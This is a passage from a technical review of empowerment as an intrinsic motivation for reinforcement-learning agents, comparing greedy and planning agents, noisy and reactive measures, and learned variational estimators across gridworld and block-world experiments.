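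No published experiment appears to measure how often an empowerment-seeking agent refuses an irreversible push. The results from the 2014 puzzles come closest, but they show where the boxes ended up, not which pushes the player could have made and didn't. A direct test would record every irreversible push available to the agent and how often it made each one, at several horizons and choosing one action at a time. The test would also need puzzles like the corridor, where an irreversible push is the only way out, to distinguish an agent that avoids traps from one that avoids pushing.

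## Does the agent plan a route to better positions or climb step by step?

An agent that follows greedy ascent can stop a few steps short of a much better position. Suppose a three-cell corridor joins a 3 by 3 room to a 5 by 5 room and opens into the middle of one side of each. The agent starts in the centre of the small room. The table lists how many cells the agent can reach from each cell on its way to the centre of the large room.

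| Position | Cells in reach, n = 2 | Cells in reach, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the small room | 10 | 12 |
| Exit of the small room | 9 | 13 |
| First corridor cell | 7 | 16 |
| Second corridor cell | 5 | 19 |
| Third corridor cell | 7 | 21 |
| Entrance of the large room | 11 | 23 |
| One cell further in | 13 | 26 |
| Centre of the large room | 13 | 27 |

With a horizon of 2, the greedy agent never leaves the small room, because every cell next to its starting cell has lower empowerment.

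A planner compares whole routes instead of single moves. If it maximises cumulative empowerment, the value of a state is the empowerment there plus the discounted value of the best state the agent can move to next:

$$V(s) = \mathfrak{E}_n(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Equations like this one, which define each state's value in terms of the values of the states that follow it, are called Bellman equations. In the world with two rooms and a horizon of 2, an agent that crosses the corridor loses 2.2 bits over the first four steps compared with staying where it is, then gains 0.1 bits at the entrance of the large room and 0.4 bits at every step after that. Without discounting, the gains have made up for the loss by the eleventh step. Crossing is still worthwhile with γ = 0.9, but with γ = 0.85 the planner stays in the small room, just like the greedy agent.

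A longer horizon can make planning unnecessary. With a horizon of 4, the count rises at every step towards the centre of the large room, so the greedy agent reaches it. An observer couldn't tell from the agent's path whether it planned the route or only compared neighbouring cells.

Greedy ascent also fails on flat stretches. Suppose the corridor has eleven cells and the horizon is 2. Away from the ends, the agent can reach five cells from any position, so no direction is better than another. If it picks at random among its five equally good actions, it needs 40 steps on average to get from the middle of the corridor to a cell with a better neighbour, four cells away. It is then as likely to end up in the small room as in the large one. A planner walks straight to the large room for any discount factor above zero.

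### Bridges, staircases and dams

Greedy agents did several things that look planned in the three-dimensional, Minecraft-like block world that Salge and colleagues built in 2014. The agent has twelve actions: it can move in four directions, take or place a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It can carry only one block. It chooses one action at a time, using estimates of its 15-step empowerment.

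The lava stream mentioned earlier divides a world of 5 by 6 by 5 blocks, and the agent starts on the smaller side. Touching lava kills it. Nearly all the agents built a bridge right away, usually with an earth block from one step away from the stream, and their behaviour differed only after that.

Salge and colleagues don't give the values that would show empowerment rising at each stage of the bridge, but there are two reasons to expect it. One is that every finished stage leaves the agent more of its 15 steps for exploring the far side. The other is the sampling. With twelve actions there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, and the program tries only 1,000 of them. If a fraction p of all sequences ends in a particular cell, the program finds that cell with a probability of

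$$1 - (1-p)^{1000}$$

Suppose that while the block is still in the ground, one sequence in 10,000 ends in a certain cell across the lava. The program then finds that cell about 10 per cent of the time. If the fraction rises to one in 1,000 once the agent holds the block, the program finds the cell 63 per cent of the time. If it rises to one in 100 once the block is in place, the program almost always finds the cell. The estimate rises at each stage, even though the agent could have reached the cell from the start.

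The agent has no plan in that it doesn't commit to a sequence of actions or remember one from turn to turn. But the program looks ahead when it calculates empowerment. It simulates 15-step action sequences with a perfect model of the world, and some of them include building the whole bridge, which takes only a few actions. Salge and colleagues used 15 steps throughout, so their experiments don't show how short the horizon could be before the agent stops building bridges.

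Another of their experiments, which tracked estimated empowerment over time, gives better evidence of step-by-step climbing. An agent that could climb one block at a time started on a bed of earth in a world of 3 by 3 by 8 blocks. It dug down, then used the blocks to build a kind of staircase to the upper levels. Apart from sampling noise, its estimated empowerment rose steadily for about 700 turns, and then the agent mostly stayed at the top of the stairs.

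A flying agent with the same decision rule dug a shaft down the middle and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. It often left the corners standing, since clearing them wasn't worth leaving the middle. Salge and colleagues also estimated that the climbing agent would have more empowerment in its own world, with the staircase, than in the world with the shaft, and that the reverse was true for the flying agent. The different structures therefore came from what each agent's body could do.

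### Death without a penalty

An action that immediately kills the agent gets the lowest possible score because a dead agent has zero bits of empowerment, as in the maze with a predator. None of these agents has a separate penalty for dying.

In a third experiment, lava spread from one corner of a world of 8 by 3 by 7 blocks, advancing once every five turns, while the agent started in the opposite corner. At first the agent moved to the middle and did various things there, because the lava had cut off only a few places and the estimates for the agent's actions were all similar, at about 55 to 65 reachable locations. From about turn 10 the estimates fell, and the agent began to respond to the lava.

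Most often, the agent placed a block at lava level and stood on it. Some of these islands were a single block, on which the agent then did nothing. Other agents dug a hole, closed it above themselves and excavated tunnels without breaking through the ceiling. In other runs, the agent stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in the roughly 50 runs that Salge and colleagues watched.

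The dams show how little the agents planned. Most of the blocks in the dams were there by accident. The agent had placed them before the lava came near, and then only needed to add or remove a few. All the runs began the same way, so the differences between the solutions came from random sampling.

A greedy agent can also lose empowerment. In the cave run that Salge and colleagues show, the empowerment estimates for all actions became very low when the agent dropped underground, and recovered as it dug. In a maze without lava, an agent can always keep its current empowerment by waiting. In the cave, the lava keeps coming, so even the best next state can be worse than the current one.

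The zero score applies only to an agent that is already dead. As with the pits earlier, a sampled sequence that kills the agent on its fifth step still adds a location to the count. The count for an agent on a one-block island should therefore include the surrounding places where it could step off and die, but the agent stays on the island because stepping off would score zero.

The sampling also helps the agent leave local peaks. With estimates from 1,000 samples, a slightly worse neighbouring state sometimes scores higher, so the agent occasionally moves there. Salge and colleagues regard this as an unexpected benefit of the method. Their agents could get past small dips that would have stopped a greedy agent with exact values, so some of their success may be due to noise. Salge and colleagues didn't run an exact greedy agent or a planner for comparison.

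### One-step empowerment, added up

A planner doesn't need a long horizon if it adds up short ones. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, use a horizon of a single step and let the discounted sum supply the rest. Their formula can mix empowerment with ordinary rewards. When the rewards have zero weight, it becomes

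$$V(s) = \max_{\pi,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(a \mid s', s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here π is the probability of each action, and q is the estimated probability that the agent took that action, given the states before and after it. If the agent chooses among four actions with equal probability and each leads to a different cell, π is ¼ and q is 1, so the logarithm is 2 bits. With the best possible q, the average of this logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the next state. Leibfried and colleagues proved that the equation has exactly one solution, and that a program can find it by starting from any values, such as zero everywhere, and applying the formula repeatedly.

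When moves are reliable, the formula reduces to a sum over the different states the agent can be in after one step:

$$V(s) = \log_2 \sum_{s'} 2^{\gamma V(s')}$$

In the nine-cell corridor from earlier, the first round of this calculation gives ordinary one-step empowerment. A greedy agent that starts at the end and follows these values stops after one move. In the second round, with γ = 0.95, the first four cells get 2.25, 2.93, 3.09 and 3.09 bits, so the second cell becomes worse than the third. In the third round, the third cell becomes worse than the fourth. Each round spreads the effect of the wall one cell further, until the middle cell has the highest value.

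Leibfried and colleagues computed these values for two 16 by 16 grids in which the agent could also move diagonally. In the first grid, moves were reliable and γ was 0.95. The highest values were in the upper right, where the agent could reach many other cells, and the lowest were near corners and in dead ends.

The second grid had two rooms with a door between them. The agent's moves were very unreliable, and γ was only 0.6, so empowerment five steps ahead had a weight of about 8 per cent. The values were highest in the middle of each room and at the door, and lowest near walls and corners, in a dead end and at the goal. The goal had a low value because the agent got no reward for reaching it and could collect no more empowerment once the episode ended there.

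These maps show the values of states, not what an agent did. An agent could use them to head for the states with the highest values, or it could follow π, the action probabilities that solve the equation. An agent that follows π prefers states with good prospects but still chooses each action at random according to these probabilities. In the corridor, it would spend more time near the middle without settling there.

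### Does the agent settle in one place?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published the main comparison between a greedy empowerment agent and a planner of another kind. Their gridworld has four rooms, each with food in one corner. The greedy five-step agent started in the centre of a room with 30 units of energy. It kept going back and forth to the food rather than settling on a single cell, but it visited only a small part of the world.

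The other agent followed the maximum occupancy principle, maximising the variety of its future actions. In runs of 50,000 steps it entered all four rooms, and it visited every cell unless the food gave it very little energy. When its energy was low, it went straight to the food with almost no random variation. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) likewise describes empowerment agents as keeping to a relatively small set of states and actions.

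*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), a follow-up study, used a 5 by 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The food was sometimes missing, and the agent could check only by going there. The empowerment agent, again with a horizon of five steps, went to one food source and explored only the area around it, while the occupancy agent travelled between the two sources about 13 times per thousand steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute the empowerment agent's behaviour to its horizon, since the sources are eight moves apart and an agent at one can't reach the other in five steps. They considered a horizon of 10, but it required too much computation.

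In both comparisons, the agents differ in several ways. The occupancy agent considers the whole discounted future instead of five steps, plans instead of comparing neighbouring states, and acts at random by design. The results therefore don't show that empowerment itself makes an agent stay in a small area.

In fact, the two theories can give exactly the same behaviour. With reliable moves, the value that the occupancy agent maximises in the four rooms is

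$$V(s) = \log_2 \sum_{a} 2^{\gamma V(s'_a)}$$

where $s'_a$ is the state that action a leads to. This is the formula for cumulative one-step empowerment, except that it sums over actions instead of next states. The occupancy agent can't choose to walk into a wall, so each of its actions leads to a different state and the two sums are identical. An agent that followed π from the equation of Leibfried and colleagues with the same discount factor would therefore wander through all four rooms in just the same way.

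Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that empowerment can't be a sum over steps, because the mutual information between a path of actions and a path of states isn't the sum of the single-step values. They prove this with an example in which one action has a random result. The two are equal when moves are reliable, as in their four-room environment. When they differ, an agent can still maximise the sum.

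However, planning alone would not have sent the empowerment agent through all four rooms. A planner that heads for the states with the most empowerment has no reason to leave a good one except to eat, and if the rooms are alike, the next room is no better. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to maximise cumulative empowerment in a closed arena. It walked to the central area and stayed there. It spread out across the arena only when they switched it to its learned skills, which make use of the available options.

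The greedy rule can explain why an agent misses a better position when empowerment dips or stays flat on the way there. It doesn't explain why the agent stays in a good position, because a planner that collects empowerment stays there too. A reward for using its options keeps an agent moving, and cumulative empowerment provides that reward only if the agent follows π.

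## How do unreliable moves change which places look safe?

An agent can lose control over where it goes even when all its moves are still available. Suppose it stands on open floor and can step north, south, east or west. In half of all runs, its actions work as labelled. In the other half, north takes it south, south takes it east, east takes it west and west takes it north. The agent doesn't know in advance which kind of run it is in.

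| Action | Ends north | Ends south | Ends east | Ends west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| East | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| West | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Every action still moves the agent, and it can still end up on any of the four cells. If it uses all four actions equally often, its next position has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the action still leaves two equally likely cells, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. No other way of choosing the actions gives more. The agent could get the same result with north and east alone, because those two never lead to the same cell, so its four moves give it no more control than two reliable ones. Over two steps, its empowerment falls from 3.17 bits to 2.14.

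### A choice between two rooms

Anthony and colleagues used this scrambling in 2014 to compare empowerment with a simple count of available moves. They returned to the player standing on a wall between two rooms. Soft-horizon empowerment had previously sent the player east about as often as west. This time, the east room had a 50 per cent chance of having scrambled directions in each run.

The rival program, greedy mobility, works out where each two-step sequence leads and counts the places the player could reach from there in two more steps. It picks the sequence with the highest count and breaks ties at random. Both programs made 1,000 choices with each version of the east room.

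| Where the player ends up | Empowerment, reliable moves | Empowerment, east room unreliable | Mobility, reliable moves | Mobility, east room unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East room | 51.8% | 0% | 32.4% | 25.5% |
| West room | 48.2% | 100% | 33.4% | 39.0% |
| On the wall | 0% | 0% | 34.2% | 35.5% |

The mobility program gains nothing by avoiding the unreliable east room, because the directions are fixed in any one run and the player can reach just as many places there as in the west room. The program still chose the east room in 25.5 per cent of its runs, down from 32.4 per cent. Anthony and colleagues say that its choices didn't change significantly, but the drop is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, and they don't explain it.

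The two rooms were tied before the change, so even a slight loss of control in the east room should have sent the player west every time. This makes the empowerment result less dramatic than it looks. The experiment doesn't show how much larger the east room would have to be to make up for the unreliable directions.

The program probably also makes the east room look worse than it is. The scrambling stays the same for a whole run, so a player who watches its first move knows the directions from then on. If it wants to reach the cell to its south-east, it can try to go south, which takes it either south or east. The target is one step away from both places, and the player now knows which action leads there. It can use the same method to be certain of reaching the cell to its north-west or of returning to its starting cell, whichever it chooses. If it commits to both actions in advance, it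 can't be certain of reaching any cell. The program scores only sequences fixed in advance, so its score leaves out what the player can achieve by choosing its second action after seeing the result of the first.

Other agents can also be a source of noise. In Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, agents moved in a continuous space, and interacting with a neighbour whose behaviour was hard to predict lowered an agent's empowerment. Agents that maximised empowerment therefore avoided collisions, even though colliding carried no penalty. The player in the ghost maze had a related reason to keep a ghost right behind it, because a ghost in that position was completely predictable.

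### The dangerous grid

In 2016, Gregor and colleagues built a gridworld in which it matters a great deal whether the empowerment measure lets the agent observe its position as it moves. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate like those of a chessboard. On one colour, the only valid moves are left and right, and on the other, up and down. Any other action, including standing still, sends the agent to the top-left corner of the map, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a valid move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was.

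An agent that observes its cell can always choose a valid direction, so it can cross the square safely, but one that commits to a sequence in advance can't adjust when a move fails. After one failure it is on the wrong colour, and its next action sends it to the corner.

Suppose that valid moves work half the time. The first action is safe because the agent knows where it starts. After that, the agent is equally likely to be on either colour, so the next action it has committed to is wrong half the time. Each further action halves its chance of staying out of the corner, to 1 in 32 after six actions. Most sequences then have the same result, so an observer who sees the result can infer little about which sequence the agent chose. In the middle of a large square, with no escape from the corner, empowerment is 1.27 bits over one step and 0.84 bits over two.

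Gregor and colleagues used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for sequences of one to six actions. Values in the square were low and fell as the sequences became longer. The corridor had the highest values, so an agent that follows this measure should go there and stay. Gregor and colleagues argue that closed-loop empowerment in the square instead grows quadratically with the number of steps, and that an agent following it should prefer the centre of the square.

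These preferences are predictions, like those from the 2005 maze. Gregor and colleagues trained a set of "options", reactive policies each meant to reach a different place, and the options learned to reach different parts of the square. This supports the claim that the square offers a lot of control, but the researchers don't report a run in which an agent chose between the square and the corridor.

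In this world, a longer horizon makes the agent's judgement worse. With a horizon of one step, the open-loop and closed-loop measures are identical, because the agent has nothing to react to before it acts. Under the open-loop measure, each extra step adds an action chosen without seeing the results of earlier ones. A greedy agent observes its cell before each move and could cross the square without difficulty, but it stays away because the open-loop measure underestimates what it can do.

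Open-loop empowerment makes the square look hopeless, even though it is manageable, because it is calculated as if the agent will fall into a trap it could easily avoid. This is almost the opposite of the mistake at cell L, the cell above the three pits. Each pit there counted as one more thing the agent could bring about, so a dangerous place looked good.

### How much does looking help?

The dangerous grid is an extreme case, so Gregor and colleagues also compared closed-loop and open-loop agents in ordinary grids with noise, where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The closed-loop agent could correct for these pushes. They trained the open-loop agent with the same algorithm but gave it only the starting and final states, so it couldn't react on the way. The table shows the number of states each agent could effectively reach, which is 2 raised to its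 empowerment in bits.

| World | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 9 by 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the smallest open grid, the closed-loop agent could effectively reach about twice as many states as an agent that couldn't see where the pushes had taken it. In the largest world with four rooms, it could reach almost ten times as many. An agent that can't see its position is likely to miss a narrow door, and its errors add up over 25 steps. Noise still greatly reduces how many states the closed-loop agent can reach. In the same 25 by 25 world, the trained agent could reach about 403 states in 25 steps without noise, compared with 45.9 with noise.

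These figures suggest that feedback often makes a large difference when moves are unreliable, even without traps. A longer horizon did harm in the dangerous grid because a single failed move could lead to a trap, but it did no harm in the 10 by 10 grid. When Gregor and colleagues doubled the number of steps there, the open-loop value rose slightly, from 3.7 to 4.1, though it would have risen more without noise.

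The table shows what trained agents achieved, and the true capacities could be higher. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that the reward in this training algorithm omits a term that matters only when moves are unreliable. This can lead the agent to learn a poorer set of behaviours, and the problem grows with the noise. The closed-loop advantage is too large and consistent to dismiss for this reason, but the exact ratios are less reliable.

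Gregor and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use open-loop sequences even to measure empowerment. That seems too strong for worlds where noise is mild and mistakes are easy to correct. In a noisy gridworld in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, for example, agents first trained on 5-step empowerment still learned a later task from less data than agents without that training.

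### Measures that let the agent react

When an agent can react to what it observes, the mutual information between all its actions and all its observations is the wrong measure of its influence, because it also counts the effect of observations on actions. Suppose a coin lands at random at every step and the agent always repeats the last result. Over two steps, its second action matches the first coin flip, so its actions and observations share 1 bit, even though the agent has no influence on the coin.

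Directed information counts only what runs the other way. With $O_i$ for the observation that follows action $A_i$, it is

$$I(A^n \to O^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_i\,;\,O_i \mid O_1,\dots,O_{i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already revealed. With the coin, every term is zero. Capdepuy proposed defining closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information over all reactive policies. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from his definition and extends directed information so that the actions and observations can cover different stretches of time. The paper also defines the reverse flow, the agent's "plasticity", as how much its observations can shape its actions. This equals the environment's empowerment over the agent.

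*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026) also uses directed information, with the whole path of states as the output. Without noise, its measure therefore counts paths instead of end states, which is the change that reversed the ranking of cell L and the three-cell corridor.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, stay closer to the original. Their measure still looks only at the state after the last action, but the agent may choose each action in the light of everything it has observed so far:

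$$\mathfrak{E}_{PR}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, I(S_{t+n}\,;\,A^n, S_{t+1},\dots,S_{t+n-1} \mid s)$$

Without noise, the intermediate states add nothing to what the actions already reveal, so the value is the same as before.

The main test is a gridworld called the Windy Bridge. A bridge three steps long, with deadly water on both sides, connects a narrow strip on the left to a large open area on the right. The agent has four moves, but with a fixed probability the wind carries it to a random neighbouring cell instead. Open-loop empowerment is moderate on the left, dips towards the middle of the bridge and rises again on the far side, so a greedy agent that starts on the left never crosses. Process empowerment rises all the way across, so an agent following the same greedy rule reaches the open area.

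In a second test, an agent had to get down a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. A fixed controller always pushed it right, into the obstacle, and greedy ascent of 3-step empowerment supplied some of its moves. Without noise, both measures guided the agent around the obstacle. When a random push replaced the chosen move at least 20 per cent of the time, only process empowerment still did. Tiomkin and colleagues designed their tests to bring out the difference between the two measures, so the results don't show how often that difference matters elsewhere.

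Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that process empowerment also has a flaw: it counts effects of chance as the agent's influence, because it includes the intermediate states in the information it measures. Suppose a gust blows the agent into one of two rooms at random, and the door shuts behind it. The agent's actions have no effect, but the room it is in after the first step still predicts the room it is in after the second, so its two-step process empowerment is 1 bit, while the directed information is zero.

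The flaw affects the comparison with open-loop empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues report that the gap between the two measures grows with the noise. Some of that gap must reflect the agent's ability to correct its course, but some may come from counting the wind's effects as well as the agent's. Tiomkin and colleagues describe a purer version that drops the intermediate states from the information but still lets the agent react to them, though they don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for computing it.

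The "skills" in *The Geometry of Empowerment* avoid this problem in another way. The agent chooses a whole reactive policy before the wind blows. If it has no control, where it ends up depends only on the wind and carries no information about its choice, so it gets zero bits here too.

### The price of reacting

Letting the agent react makes empowerment much harder to calculate. Suppose the agent has four moves and the wind can carry it to any neighbouring cell. Over three steps, there are only 64 fixed sequences of moves. A reactive plan needs a move for the starting cell, for each of the four cells the agent could be on after one step, and for each of the nine it could be on after two. That makes 14 choices with four options each, so there are $4^{14}$, or about 268 million, reactive plans.

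Tiomkin and colleagues use their own version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which stores the probability of each action after each possible history instead of listing the plans, and improves these probabilities in turn until they settle. But with four actions and four possible landing cells, there are 16 histories after one step, 256 after two and more than a million after five. The program can update different time steps in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of histories. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, a program may be able to merge many histories.

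Larger worlds require an approximation of empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues used learned skills to estimate a lower bound on closed-loop empowerment, and trained agents in the survival game Crafter for a billion steps. A low estimate can mean that a place offers little control, or only that the agent hasn't yet learned what it can do there.

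## Can an agent learn these preferences without being given a map?

The programs that produced the exact results were given the full rules of their worlds. To count the cells within five steps of a dead end in the 2005 maze, a program needs the position of every wall. In the key world, Ji and colleagues also computed every empowerment value from known rules, and the agent learned only how to collect those values. These agents leave dead ends because empowerment, computed beforehand from a complete map, is low there.

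An agent in an unfamiliar maze has to learn what its actions do before it can estimate its empowerment anywhere. Researchers disagreed about whether empowerment would motivate this learning. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, suggested it would not, because seeking control isn't the same as seeking information. Salge and colleagues speculated that it might, since an agent needs an accurate model to control what it will observe.

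### Guessing the actions from the outcome

The usual way to estimate empowerment without a map starts by turning mutual information round. Instead of asking how well the actions predict the outcome, one asks how well the outcome reveals the actions:

$$I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) = H(A^n \mid s) - H(A^n \mid S_{t+n}, s)$$

The first term is easy to compute because the agent knows how often it chooses each action sequence. The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the sequence once you know where the agent ended up. Its exact value depends on the rules of the world, which the agent doesn't know.

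A second neural network, the guesser, gets around this. It sees the starting state and the end state and gives a probability, q, for each sequence the agent might have used. On average, a guesser with the wrong probabilities is more surprised by the truth than one with the right probabilities. Using its surprise in place of the second term can therefore only make the result too low. With ω for the probability that the agent chooses a sequence, this gives the variational lower bound:

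$$I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(a^n \mid s, s_{t+n})}{\omega(a^n \mid s)}\right]$$

To estimate the right-hand side, the agent only has to try sequences, record where they lead and check the guesses.

If an agent chooses with equal probability among four moves that lead to four different cells, a perfect guesser gives the true value of 2 bits. The estimate falls to 1.49 bits if the guesser gives the right move a probability of 70 per cent, and to zero if it gives each move 25 per cent. If it gives the right move only 1 per cent, the estimate is −4.64 bits, although true empowerment is never negative.

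The guesser doesn't have to tell apart sequences that end in the same cell. On the open board, five two-step sequences return to the start, which is one of 13 reachable cells. At the optimum, the agent uses each of these five with probability 1/65, and the best guess gives each of them probability 1/5, which is 13 times as high. For a straight two-step walk, the agent's probability is 1/13 and the guess is certain, so the ratio is again 13, and the bound agrees with the exact count.

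*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that inferring an action from its result is usually easier than predicting what will happen next. In a simple grid, only one action explains a move between two neighbouring cells, but an agent in the middle has four possible next cells. An empowerment estimate can still be too low if the guesses are poor or the agent isn't yet choosing its actions in the way that achieves the channel capacity.

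### Rooms seen as pixels

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende used this bound to estimate 5-step empowerment from images. Their guesser predicts the five actions one at a time, so it never has to list all 3,125 sequences. Training alternates between improving the guesser and making the agent more likely to choose sequences the guesser can identify. Another network learns to estimate empowerment directly from an image.

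The tests used rooms with at most 400 states, small enough to compute the exact empowerment values with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The learning system received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. The learned and exact maps looked alike, with the highest values in the centre of a large room and of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a world with two rooms. For the two-room world, the correlation between learned and exact values was 1.00, with an R² of 0.90. A straight line fitted to points with a correlation of 1.00 would also have an R² of 1.00, so the lower figure presumably compares the values directly. If so, the estimates have the right pattern but are somewhat off in size.

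Mohamed and Rezende argue that an agent would behave the same with either map because only the location of the maximum matters. But a greedy agent also needs neighbouring cells to be ranked correctly along the whole route to that maximum. Cells with 45 and 46 others in reach differ by only 0.03 bits, and a correlation that rounds to 1.00 could still allow errors of that size. The greedy rule also requires the agent to know which state each action leads to, so it still needs one step of the map. The maps cover every location, so they show what the networks can learn from experience of the whole room, but not whether an agent would gather that experience itself.

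The researchers then added things that change, which made exact calculation impractical:

- In a world with two rooms and a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key. Once the agent had the key, the highest values were near the door.
- In a corridor with flowing lava, the agent placed bricks to stop the flow. In a maze that the lava would eventually fill, it walled off the entrance to a corridor and stayed safe behind the wall. It chose each of its nine possible actions by comparing the expected empowerment one step later.
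- In a continuous 3D simulation, a predator chased the agent and sent it to a random place if it caught it. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

The result with the key resembles that of the 2026 key world, but the horizon here is much shorter, so a key on the far side of a large room would not attract a greedy agent. The predator also works differently from death in the 2005 thought experiment. Capture lowers empowerment here because the agent can't control where it will reappear. For all three worlds, the paper gives pictures and example runs but no success rates, so it shows that the behaviour can occur but not how reliably.

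### Why unfamiliar places score low

The guesser can only recognise what it has practised, and Gregor and colleagues found in 2016 that this can keep an agent from exploring. Their first algorithm gave the agent 30 options to learn. The agent picked one at random, and the guesser tried to name it from the agent's final position. The reward, in bits, was

$$r = \log_2 30 + \log_2 q$$

If the guesser gives the right option a probability of 1, the reward is 4.91 bits. When the agent enters a corner it has never visited, the guesser may associate that part of the grid with another option and give the right one a probability of one in a thousand. The reward is then −5.06 bits, and training teaches the agent to avoid the corner. The agent will never learn how to use the corner, even if it is an excellent place to be.

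Gregor and colleagues write that an agent should head for states where it expects to have the most control after learning, but their reward measures only the control it has now. Their first algorithm learned options that led to different parts of a small grid, but it failed when they replaced its linear functions with neural networks. They got it to work again by alternating between training the agent with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the agent fixed.

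The second algorithm drops the separate options and trains the guesser to predict each action from the current and final observations. Every walk has a final observation, so the guesser can learn from any experience, including random walks. In a 25 by 25 grid with four rooms, a random 25-step walk covers a distance of only about five cells and rarely gets through a door. The trained agent walked straight through the doors, and its end points were spread roughly evenly over the cells it could reach. Adding two randomly moving objects did not change the empowerment it achieved. The agent learned to use its options well, but its reward did not encourage it to look for places with more of them.

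*From Curiosity to Competence* shows the same difficulty without neural networks. Its simplest agent starts in a corner of a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava, and learns what its actions do by counting results. Before the agent has tried an action in a state, it treats every outcome as equally likely. All actions in an unvisited state therefore look the same, and the agent estimates its empowerment there as zero bits. A single try raises the estimated probability of the observed outcome to about 99 per cent, so the first state the agent gets to know looks better than all the others. In five runs of 10,000 steps, the empowerment-seeking agent stayed in its starting state and never died.

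But the agent's one-step horizon alone could explain why it stayed in the corner. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and its state includes the direction it faces. Even against a wall, these actions have three different results, because each turn changes its direction and trying to move forward leaves its state unchanged. Every state on ordinary floor therefore has 1.58 bits of empowerment, so even with a perfect map, the agent would have no reason to leave the corner. The experiment can't separate the effect of ignorance from the effect of the short horizon.

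A second agent in the same study learned its own model of the world from images. It explored the room where it started, but in a million steps it never got through the gap between walls and lava. An agent rewarded for improving its world model (information gain) explored the most but often slid across the ice into the lava. An agent given the sum of both rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there.

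Massari and colleagues found more encouraging results in three small grid tasks where an agent gets a reward only for reaching a final goal. They compared a standard learning agent with two others that received an extra reward, one for novelty and one inspired by empowerment. The table shows the average number of steps, over ten runs, before each agent solved the task reliably. A run in which the agent never did so counts as ten million steps.

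| Task | No extra reward | Novelty | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Key and locked door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Key behind a door off a corridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The empowerment-inspired reward helped a lot in the three rooms, slightly in the corridor and not at all in the second task. Two networks predict the agent's next view, but only one of them receives the agent's action as input, and the reward is the difference between their errors. The agent therefore earns reward for actions that make a visible difference, such as opening a door, whereas empowerment would reward it for being somewhere it could take such actions. This may be why the reward helped with exploration. The result doesn't show that an agent seeking empowered states would have left the first room.

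### Learning skills or seeking good places to use them

Much recent work that uses the word "empowerment" is about learning skills. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) uses the term interchangeably with mutual information skill learning. The same bound applies, except that the guesser predicts a skill instead of a sequence of actions, and training makes the skills easy to tell apart. The paper describes two situations in which an agent stands beside a door that may be open or locked. According to its theory, a well-trained guesser's internal description of the starting state differs between the two situations, because the agent can do more from beside the open door. An agent would need this information to prefer the open door, but a skill learner has no reward for going there.

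Learning from images is also still difficult. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 rewards of this general kind, including empowerment and skill learning. In one test, agents freely explored a version of the survival game Crafter, which takes place on a large grid, using images as input. After five million steps, many of the empowerment and skill methods had prepared the agent no better than random actions. They suspect that the variational estimators work poorly with such complex observations, but add that the type of control may also matter.

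*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al., October 2026) uses separate policies to look for empowered states and to carry out skills. In Crafter, the first policy acts for 100 steps, and then the second runs a randomly chosen skill for up to 900 more. A predictor tries to identify the skill from its starting state and a later state. The predictor's success, averaged over eight skills, estimates the empowerment of the starting state, and the first policy learns to reach states with high estimates.

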